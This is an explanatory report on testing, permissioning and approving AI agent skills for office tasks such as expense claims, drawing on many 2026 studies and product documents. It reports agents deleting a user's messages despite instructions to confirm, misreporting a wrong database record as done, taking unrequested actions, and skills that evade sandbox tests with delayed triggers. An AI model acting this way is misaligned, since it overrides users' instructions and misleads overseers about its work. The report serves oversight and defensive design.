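The researchers tested 226 popular public skills in 23 occupational categories. With GPT-5.4 in Codex, agents passed 94.6% of checklist items with the skills and 76.3% without them. The gain was larger for office administration, at 27.9 points. The gain also depended heavily on the harness. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the office skills added 42.5 points in Claude Code and 11.8 in OpenCode, another coding agent. Depending on the model and harness, agents did worse with the skill than without it on 3.8% to 10.9% of tasks. Each condition had only one run, so some of these differences are due to chance.

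To assess safety, SkillAudit first scans the files for 21 risk patterns, then runs a test for each finding. With GPT-5.4, it rated 17 of the 226 skills (7.5%) as "risky". The threshold for that rating is lenient, because a skill starts with 100 points, loses at most 15 for a confirmed high-severity finding, and is rated "risky" only if it scores below 80. A skill with one confirmed theft of credentials could therefore receive the milder rating of "caution". Another 128 skills had no findings in the scan, so SkillAudit gave them full marks without running any safety tests.

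The runs also showed how much the danger depends on which model executes the skill. For the same findings, the tests confirmed 23% of the risks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 37% with GPT-5.1 and 53% with GPT-5.4. Sonnet refused risky steps more often.

SkillAudit bases its tests on the skill itself, which is a serious flaw when the skill is learned. If the skill misstates what its author wanted, the tests will probably repeat the mistake. Suppose the skill file mistakenly contains the line "Choose Travel", and SkillAudit writes a five-item checklist for a hotel bill that includes "the claim is under Travel". With the skill, the agent passes all five items. Without it, the agent chooses Accommodation, the sensible category, and passes four. The gain is (5 − 4) ÷ 5, or 20 points, so the clerk's report would count the error as a benefit. A model with common sense might instead write "the category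 fits the expense", but it has no way to check which rule this clerk wanted. *Work2Skill*'s final self-review has the same limitation, because the model rereads its own SKILL.md against a checklist.

There is good evidence of this problem in ordinary software. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) planted faults in 145 past changes to three open-source projects and had a model write tests from the faulty code. Between 8% and 17% of the tests enforced the fault, meaning they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct version. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. The study kept tests that failed on the faulty code, but existing tools discard them and so can't reveal the fault at all.

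The faults were small artificial changes to code, so the percentages won't carry over to prose skills, but the mechanism probably will. If the clerk later corrects "Choose Travel", the saved test will start to fail, and the clerk may conclude that the correction broke the skill.

### Tests from the person who knows the job

A test can reveal a wrong rule in a skill only if the expected result comes from somewhere other than the skill. *LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) met this condition for 28 Windows tasks, such as adding a patient to a dental practice's records. For each task, it defined the starting state, the correct final state and the changes that the agent must not make. Domain experts reviewed 18 of these definitions. Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote a procedure from one screen recording of an expert doing the task. The separate definition, rather than the recording, determined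 what counted as correct.

Each agent ran every task once in a fresh virtual machine, a simulated computer that the researchers discarded afterwards. Instead of relying on the agent's report, the researchers used software to compare the files and databases before and after the run. The table gives percentages of the 28 tasks, first with a procedure that an expert wrote, then with the one from the recording.

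| Executor | Completed correctly | Wrong result or unwanted change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 → 50.0 | 10.7 → 10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0 → 53.6 | 17.9 → 17.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.4 → 46.4 | 14.3 → 14.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.9 → 25.0 | 35.7 → 35.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 7.1 → 10.7 | 7.1 → 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.6 → 3.6 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

For the four models that completed a useful share of the tasks, the recorded procedures led to many more failures but no more damage. Most of the additional failures left the records unchanged, so someone could redo the task. The recordings contained no keyboard log, and a recorder that captures more might produce better procedures. With one run per task, each task counts for 3.6 points, so small differences mean little.

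In one run, the agent reported that it had added a patient and returned a plausible record, but the database contained the insurance number 4212505 instead of 1234567890. The tests have to examine the stored data because a clerk who read only the agent's final message would have approved this record.

The clerk can write such tests on a small scale. The draft in the worked review adds a note to any claim over €50, whereas the clerk added the note because the trip was on a Sunday. Three invented receipts are enough to separate the two rules:

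| Test claim | What the draft does | What the clerk wants | Test drawn from the draft | Clerk's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €62, Sunday (as recorded) | Adds a note | A note | Passes | Passes |
| €62, Tuesday | Adds a note | No note | Passes | Fails |
| €30, Sunday | Adds no note | A note | Passes | Fails |

Repeating the recorded claim won't reveal a difference between the two rules, because both give the same answer for it. The clerk should write down the expected results before running the tests, and preferably before reading the draft, since a plausible €50 limit in the draft could influence what they expect.

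Software can produce many more test claims by changing the date, amount or type of receipt. In *AppAgent-Claw*, a reviewer confirms which recorded text inputs may safely change in later runs, so those are natural inputs to vary. These variants are good for finding details left over from the recording, such as an old date. But somebody still has to supply the right answer for each one, as the benchmarks' graders did for the changed tasks in *Work2Skill*. Otherwise, the tests can't show whether filing a hotel bill under Travel is correct.

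Some variants require less knowledge from the clerk because the change should make no difference. Renaming the receipt or adding a newer payslip to the folder shouldn't affect which file the agent attaches. If it does, the clerk has found a fault without working out a new answer. This would catch the fault in line 5 but not the €50 limit, because to test the limit this way, the clerk would have to know that the day matters and the amount doesn't.

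A test should also give a different result if the agent ignores the skill. Han and colleagues made this the most important requirement in their instructions to the models that reviewed their test tasks. If an agent would choose Accommodation for a hotel bill anyway, a correct result doesn't show that it followed the skill. The Sunday note is a better test, because an agent without the skill would have no reason to add one. Running each test once without the skill is an easy way to check.

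A model can help turn the clerk's rules into tests if it works from the rules and not from the skill. Ma (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, gave five models plain-language requirements based on ten real software bugs, without showing them the code. The models' checks agreed more closely with the requirements than with the software under test. Ma calls this a pilot, and ten bugs are too few to show how reliable the method is. Still, it is easy to ask for the tests in a new conversation where the model hasn't seen SKILL.md.

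### What a series of clean runs proves

Suppose the agent handles every test claim correctly. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean runs, no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
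| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 runs, 3 ÷ n is a good approximation of the bound. Twenty clean runs are still compatible with a skill that gets one claim in eight wrong. A single failure in 20 runs would raise the bound to about 22%. At five minutes each, 300 runs would take 25 hours, and a person or a program would have to check every result.

The bound means that if the failure rate were 14% or more, at most about one clerk in 20 would see 20 clean runs. That doesn't make it 95% likely that the rate is below 14%. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) applies the same kind of calculation to agents' missions. The calculation holds only if the missions are independent and come from the same distribution.

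Office tests can easily break these conditions. If a fifth of the clerk's receipts have handwritten tips that the agent always misreads, twenty runs on train tickets would all succeed and give a bound of 14% on the failure rate, although the true rate is 20%. A random selection of last year's receipts would be a much fairer test.

Random selection tends to miss rare cases. If the expense site warns about a duplicate on one claim in 200, a random set of 20 claims has about a 90% chance of containing no such claim. The clerk should test the duplicate warning deliberately, but leave that run out of the calculation because it wasn't chosen at random.

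The clerk also has to set the number of runs in advance, because a skill that fails 10% of the time will eventually produce 20 clean runs in a row if the clerk keeps trying. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which uses the formula for false alarms in detecting AI-written text, warns that using the results to decide when to stop requires a different method. After correcting the skill or changing the model, the clerk should start counting again.

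The formula is much less useful for a stranger's skill. An attacker can make a script wait for a certain date or for a file that the sandbox lacks, so even 300 clean runs may never meet the condition. SkillSentry's decoys handle this better than more runs would, but they work only if the model reading the files detects the condition.

### What a sandbox can't reproduce

Many office skills depend on things that a tester can't copy. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsVote*, had a model profile more than a million public skills, partly to find those suitable for automatic testing. A suitable skill had to meet three criteria:

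- Software can judge success with little ambiguity.
- A sandbox can reproduce the environment and reset it between runs.
- Testers can create many tasks and correct answers at reasonable cost.

The second criterion rules out skills that fundamentally depend on private accounts, live or changing web content, real people, unstable outside services, or side effects that a sandbox can't accurately reproduce. It also rules out skills that would no longer be essentially the same if a tester replaced these things with imitations.

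The clerk's expense skill does fairly well on the first and third criteria. Software can check whether a claim is in the Submitted list with the right amount, and the clerk can easily invent receipts. The skill does worse on the second, because it needs the clerk's login, the employer's site and a response from J. Ortiz. Liu and colleagues used the criteria to select skills for benchmarks, so failing one doesn't make a skill dangerous, but it does mean a test run will leave out part of the job.

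An imitation of the site can partly fill the gap. *CUA-Gym* (2026) provides imitation web apps that look like well-known ones. They have no sign-in, use invented data and replace payments, notifications and sharing between accounts with fixed responses. An agent can practise filling in forms there, but the clerk wouldn't learn what happens when a login expires halfway through a claim.

Faithful copies also take a lot of work to build. *ClawsBench* (2026) provides copies of Gmail, Google Calendar, Docs, Drive and Slack. The researchers compared these with real accounts, fixed 11 recurring types of bug and documented 65 quirks of the real services. They copied only the interfaces that programs use, but a skill that clicks through pages also needs the screens. Few employers will pay for a copy of an expense site that includes both.

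Simulating the site with a model is cheaper. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) uses a model to generate the responses of customer-support tools, because tests on the live tools could change real customers' data and would run into usage limits. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) takes a similar approach and leaves testing of the tools themselves to other methods. In the clerk's case, a simulated site would behave like a typical expense site. It would show the warning about receipts more than 30 days old only if somebody had described it to the model, and the warnings that nobody remembers are the most likely to cause trouble.

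Testers sometimes use real services with separate accounts instead, which is more realistic but gives them less control. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) imitates most tools but connects to a real Slack workspace, because Slack is hard to reproduce. *SpecOps* (2026) tests agents on real email accounts, where testers could send new messages to an inbox but couldn't choose the sender's domain or backdate a message. If the expense skill took its receipts from email, testers using this setup couldn't give it one that appeared to have arrived six weeks ago.

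If the employer's site has a test account or lets users save drafts, the clerk can test every step before the Submit button on the real pages. This is probably the best test most people have, provided that saving a draft doesn't notify anyone and the agent obeys the instruction to stop before submitting. It doesn't test the submission or anything after it. Ortiz may approve the claim, reject it or reply with a question about the hotel, and any questions from a model playing Ortiz would be guesses at what Ortiz would ask.

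## Permissions, approvals and records when a skill runs

The clerk can't invent test claims that cover every real receipt. This matters less if software limits what the agent can do. If the agent can't send email while it files a claim, nobody has to work out whether an odd receipt might lead it to email the wrong person.

A capability is a specific permission, such as writing to one folder or contacting one website. Software outside the model enforces it, whereas an instruction in a skill works only if the agent running the skill obeys. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming and didn't stop when she told it to. If it had lacked permission to delete messages, it could not have deleted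 them even when it ignored her instructions.

### A permission list for the expense skill

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes that every skill come with a list of the capabilities it needs, drawn from a short fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary includes reading files in a given place, contacting a given website, running a program, posting to a channel and paying a given amount. It has separate entries for file changes that the harness can undo and those it can't.

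An action is reversible if the harness has a recent copy of whatever the action changes and can restore it without anyone else's help. An edit that the harness holds in memory until the operation succeeds is reversible. Sending an email, posting in public and making a payment are irreversible, and so is deleting a file from a server that the harness doesn't control.

The corrected expense skill from the worked review would need only a few permissions:

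| Action | Limit | Can the harness undo it? | Ask the clerk first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Only the receipt supplied with the request | Nothing to undo | No |
| Open a website | Only the expense site | Nothing to undo | No |
| Save a draft claim | The clerk's own account, up to €500 | Only if the site lets it delete drafts | No |
| Submit a claim | One per request, up to €500, to J. Ortiz or the approver named in the request | No | Yes |
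| Anything else | Not permitted | | |

Under Metere's definition, saving a draft is irreversible too, because the harness has no copy of the employer's database. But if the clerk can easily delete drafts, asking for approval of each one would be a nuisance with little benefit.

With this list in force, several faults become harmless even if no reviewer finds them. The agent can't attach a payslip from the Downloads folder, because it can't open the payslip. It can't follow a stranger's instruction to send receipts to an outside address, because it doesn't have permission. If the executor types €6,200 instead of €62, the €500 limit stops the claim. The list doesn't block "Choose Travel", however. The reviewer can therefore concentrate on what the agent might put in a claim.

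Enforcing the list is harder than writing it. If the agent uses a plugin with separate tools for saving and submitting a claim, the harness can easily treat them differently. If the agent works through the screen, both actions are clicks, and the harness has to work out what each click will do. The employer can avoid this problem by giving the agent its own account on the expense site that can save drafts but not submit them. Microsoft recommends dedicated accounts with few privileges for OpenClaw, mainly because of malicious skills and text, but such accounts also limit the harm an agent can do by mistake.

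### Four levels of verification

Metere proposes using how thoroughly a skill has been checked to decide which irreversible actions need a person's approval. Each skill starts at the lowest of four levels of checking, and a signed file records its level.

| Level | What somebody has established | When the harness asks a person |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing | Before every irreversible action |
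| Declared | A trusted person has examined the skill and vouches that it stays within its permission list | Only before irreversible actions outside the list |
| Tested | The skill has also passed tests with agents that were told to be destructive | As for "declared", but the harness also checks its log against actual changes and aborts if they differ |
| Formal | A machine-checkable proof shows that the skill stays within its list | As for "tested" |

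Metere calls the formal level aspirational. The paper is also inconsistent about actions outside the list. The harness refuses them in one section and refers them to the approver in another. Refusal is better for the expense skill, which needs only its four permissions.

The operator sets the level before a session starts, and the agent can't raise it. If the agent tries to edit a skill it has loaded, the harness treats the edit as an irreversible action that needs approval. The edited skill must then be verified again before the next session, because otherwise an agent could rewrite a trusted skill and the new version would still be trusted.

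This scheme rewards people for checking skills, because each check saves them interruptions later. That seems reasonable for a stranger's package, but it can let errors through in a recorded skill. All four levels concern whether a skill stays within its list, and a skill that always chooses Travel stays within its list even when Travel is wrong. If a colleague vouches for the skill, the harness will submit claims without asking anyone, and the clerk loses the last chance to notice a misfiled hotel bill. Whatever the skill's level, the clerk should keep the confirmation question before submission until the agent has handled a good variety of real claims correctly.

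### Comparing the log with what changed

An approval is useful only if the agent then does what the person approved. Metere proposes checking this after a run by comparing two lists. S is the list of irreversible actions that the log records as approved and successfully carried out. D is the list of changes that someone finds by comparing the data before and after the run. Each entry consists of an operation and its target, and the run passes if:

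D = S

Repeated entries count separately, so two submissions of the same claim need two approvals. In this invented log, the agent was supposed to submit four claims:

| Logged as approved and carried out | Found on the expense site | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Submit claim 1041 | Claim 1041 submitted | Match |
| No entry | Claim 1042 submitted | Mismatch: nobody approved it |
| Submit claim 1043 | Claim 1043 still a draft | Mismatch: the entry is false, or the action failed silently |
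| Submit claim 1044 | Claim 1045 submitted | Mismatch: wrong target |
| Submit claim 1046 | Claim 1046 submitted, with a hotel bill under Travel | Match |

A single mismatch fails the whole run.

Metere reports 27,000 simulated runs, in which two to eight agents worked on up to 200 small files. Metere's program injected no fault in 5,400 runs and one of four faults in each of the other 21,600. The four faults were the three kinds of mismatch in the table, with false entries and silent failures counted separately. The comparison caught every fault and raised no false alarms.

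The runs show that the software makes the comparison correctly, but not how often real agents produce these faults. Metere injected the faults, which the comparison catches by definition. Metere also works for Enclawed, a company developing such a system.

In a separate test, models from ten families wrote 4,816 attacks, and Metere ran them through the system on two messaging services. The system blocked 76.3% of them, or 80.2% with an added behaviour monitor. Metere attributes the misses to attacks that the models had written incorrectly, so there was nothing to detect.

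The main limit, which Metere acknowledges and the last row of the table shows, is that the comparison ignores content. The right action on the right target can pass with the wrong amount, category or attachment. An attacker could exploit this, but wrong content is also the most likely kind of error in a learned skill. In *LegacyWorld*, the agent that saved a new patient with the wrong insurance number would probably have passed.

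The comparison also misses an agent that reads private data and sends it out through a channel the log doesn't cover, because copying data doesn't change it. The comparison also needs a reliable view of the data, which is easy to get for a folder of files, but for the expense site someone would have to download the claims before and after each run. If Ortiz approved a claim between the two downloads, that change would appear without a log entry.

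### How often to ask

If software can't judge the content of a claim, a person has to, but people disagree about how often an agent should stop and ask.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 agent products asked people to approve actions during a run. They argue that a model can't fully replace the person, because the user's intent is often missing from the request. This argument is particularly strong for recorded skills. But they accept that frequent approval requests turn users into "OK-button machines".

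Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests, although they reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the 97% doesn't prove carelessness. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives stronger evidence of it. Partway through a coding session, the organisers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

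The gap is too large to dismiss, although Anthropic used these figures to justify making the automated check the default, and testers might have been more careful with their own projects. Simon Willison, a software blogger, accepts that the check is better than constant approvals but points out that it misses 11% of dangerous commands. Its 89% catch rate also doesn't apply to honest errors, because the check targets destructive, irreversible and outward-facing actions. It may well flag the submission of a claim, but it can't detect that this clerk's hotel bills don't belong under Travel.

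Users who tire of approval requests also turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Letting the agent act without approval contributed to 80 of them, and approval requests with too little information to judge contributed to 31. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since these may reflect fatigue. A product that offers to stop asking after ten approvals could turn approvals the clerk gave out of boredom into a standing permission.

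Setting rules in advance did badly in Yan's experiment, in which 113 people who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. One group approved each action, and another approved only those a model had picked out. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action.

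The group with rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for the group that reviewed every action and 54% for the group with the model's help. The group with rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. These approvals weren't all mistakes, as people may have been glad that the assistant offered to phone the airport. Yan recruited some of the third group separately, so the comparison isn't fully randomised.

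Rules for one skill should be easier to set than rules for a whole day of varied work. The clerk knows that filing a claim never involves deleting files or reading private messages, and can choose "never" for both without blocking any step of the task.

The information shown in an approval request also matters. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so a request that shows only these looks fine. As in Metere's comparison, the fault is in the content.

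Hossain and colleagues had 80 people make 960 decisions about such requests, half of them unsafe. The table shows how often people approved them, depending on what they saw.

| What the person saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
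| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly seems to help. Organising it gave a further adjusted gain of 7.9 points, but this could be chance, since the range runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Even with the best version, people let through about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they would probably be less alert in an office, where far fewer requests are unsafe.

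For the clerk, this evidence favours asking rarely and showing a lot. At about 32 actions per claim, approving every action for ten claims would mean 320 questions. Asking only before submission would mean ten, and each could look like this:

```
Submit claim 1046 to J. Ortiz?

€148.00, Hotel Adler, 14 November
Category: Travel
Attached: hotel-adler.pdf

You can't withdraw a claim after submitting it.
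```

If the request read only "Allow click on Submit?", the clerk would have no chance to notice the category. The last line makes clear whether the action can be undone, as Salerno and colleagues advise.

### Safeguards in current products

Claude Cowork runs code in an isolated environment, usually on Anthropic's servers. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, the cloud environment can't reach the user's home or company network, and Anthropic removes the environment when the session ends. The isolation protects the clerk's computer from a malicious script, but it doesn't limit what Claude does through the clerk's accounts, so it doesn't stop a wrong claim from reaching the employer. When Claude controls the user's own screen, it works without a sandbox but asks before using each app.

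Anthropic and OpenAI now both offer automated screening in place of most approvals. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that its version, Auto mode, would become the default in most of its apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Connectors, which link Claude to other services, have their own permission settings. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, a connector tool set to "Always allow" usually skips both the automated check and the request for approval. "Always ask" is better for a tool that submits claims, but it covers only that tool, so an agent that can also submit claims through the browser might do so without asking.

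In Codex, a separate agent reviews requests to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI argues that another agent should make this decision because an agent trying to finish a task is under pressure to treat a limit as an obstacle. OpenAI reports that sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval, and that the reviewing agent approves around 99% of requests. Like the 97% for Anthropic's users, that figure alone can't show whether the reviewer is too lenient. Users still decide whether Codex can use an app through Computer Use.

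In every Cowork mode, Claude must get explicit permission before permanently deleting a file. Anthropic describes no equivalent rule for submitting a form, but it advises against scheduling tasks that send messages, make purchases or are otherwise hard to undo. The clerk could follow this advice by scheduling the agent to prepare drafts, then submitting them personally.

Administrators can set some limits for everyone. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* lists switches for Auto mode, the built-in browser and network access. The network limits don't cover web search or Claude's extension for Chrome. By default, members can't permanently approve connector tools that change data. Companies can also send a record of Claude's tool calls and people's approval decisions to their own monitoring systems. OpenAI gives companies one setting that turns off both Computer Use and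 recording.

### Review before a skill spreads

A skill becomes riskier when colleagues start using it, since they know less about what its author intended. Anthropic's *Provision and manage skills for your organization* describes three settings for publishing skills to a company's library: "Off", "Open" and "Requires review". With "Requires review", a reviewer sees every file, any scan result and, for an update, the changes. The reviewer approves one fixed version, while the author can keep editing a private copy.

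Team plans lack the malware scanner and normally start on "Open", which lets skills into the library without review. Under that setting, a clerk could publish "Choose Travel" to the whole company before anyone else had read it. Switching to "Requires review" is an easy improvement, though owners' own submissions still skip review.

The reviewer will find it easier to spot harm than a misreading of the recording, because the recording isn't on Anthropic's list of what the reviewer sees. The author can add notes to a submission, and should use them to explain any line that depends on local knowledge.

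Sharing a skill directly with colleagues bypasses the library. Anthropic's *Use skills in Claude* explains that recipients have to turn the skill on, but later edits reach them automatically the next time they use it. A mistaken edit can therefore spread within a day, and so can a malicious one if somebody takes over the author's account. With a published skill that requires review, everyone stays on the approved version until a reviewer approves the next one. The company's audit log records who shared a skill with whom, but not the skill's contents.

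OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT* describes separate permissions to create, share, publish and install skills. Administrators can see who owns each skill, how many people use it and how often they ran it in the last 30 days, which helps them decide which skills to review first. These controls may not apply to skills in Codex.

### Records that tie an approval to a version

An approval applies to particular files, so the record should include a checksum of them. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* recommends computing the checksum at review and verifying it at deployment. It also recommends pinning the version that agents use. In Anthropic's API, a request that doesn't specify a version gets the latest one, so anyone who uploads a new version immediately changes what the agents do. Keeping the previous version lets the company go back if the new one fails.

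The same guide says that authors shouldn't review their own skills. This is good advice for finding malice and carelessness, but a learned skill also needs its author to check the intent. A record for the expense skill might look like this:

```
Skill        Expense claims, version 3
Fingerprint  a41c...9e07
Reviewed by  The clerk (intent) and a colleague (harm), 2 December 2026
Runs with    Claude Opus 5.5 in Cowork, built-in browser
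Permissions  Expense site, supplied receipt, one submission up to €500
Evidence     Line 3: the clerk's explanation (Ortiz asks about weekends)
             Line 6: screenshot of the 30-day warning
Tests        14 invented claims, all filed as expected
```

The evidence entries let a later reviewer find out why a line is there without searching the whole recording. The clerk should copy the screenshots that matter, with private details cropped out, because deleting the Cowork task deletes the originals. If the reason never appeared on the screen, as with Ortiz and weekends, a written explanation will be the only evidence.

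If the fingerprint has changed, a reviewer should reread the whole file and repeat the tests. Switching models doesn't alter the fingerprint, so the record also includes the model's name, and the clerk should rerun the test claims when the model changes.

Changes to the expense site are the hardest to notice because they alter neither the skill file nor the model and may come without warning. To help catch these changes, the clerk can add a line to the skill such as "If the form has a required field that these steps don't mention, stop and ask." The agent may not always follow this instruction, but when it does, it asks about a new project code field instead of inventing a code, and the clerk knows that the skill needs another review.
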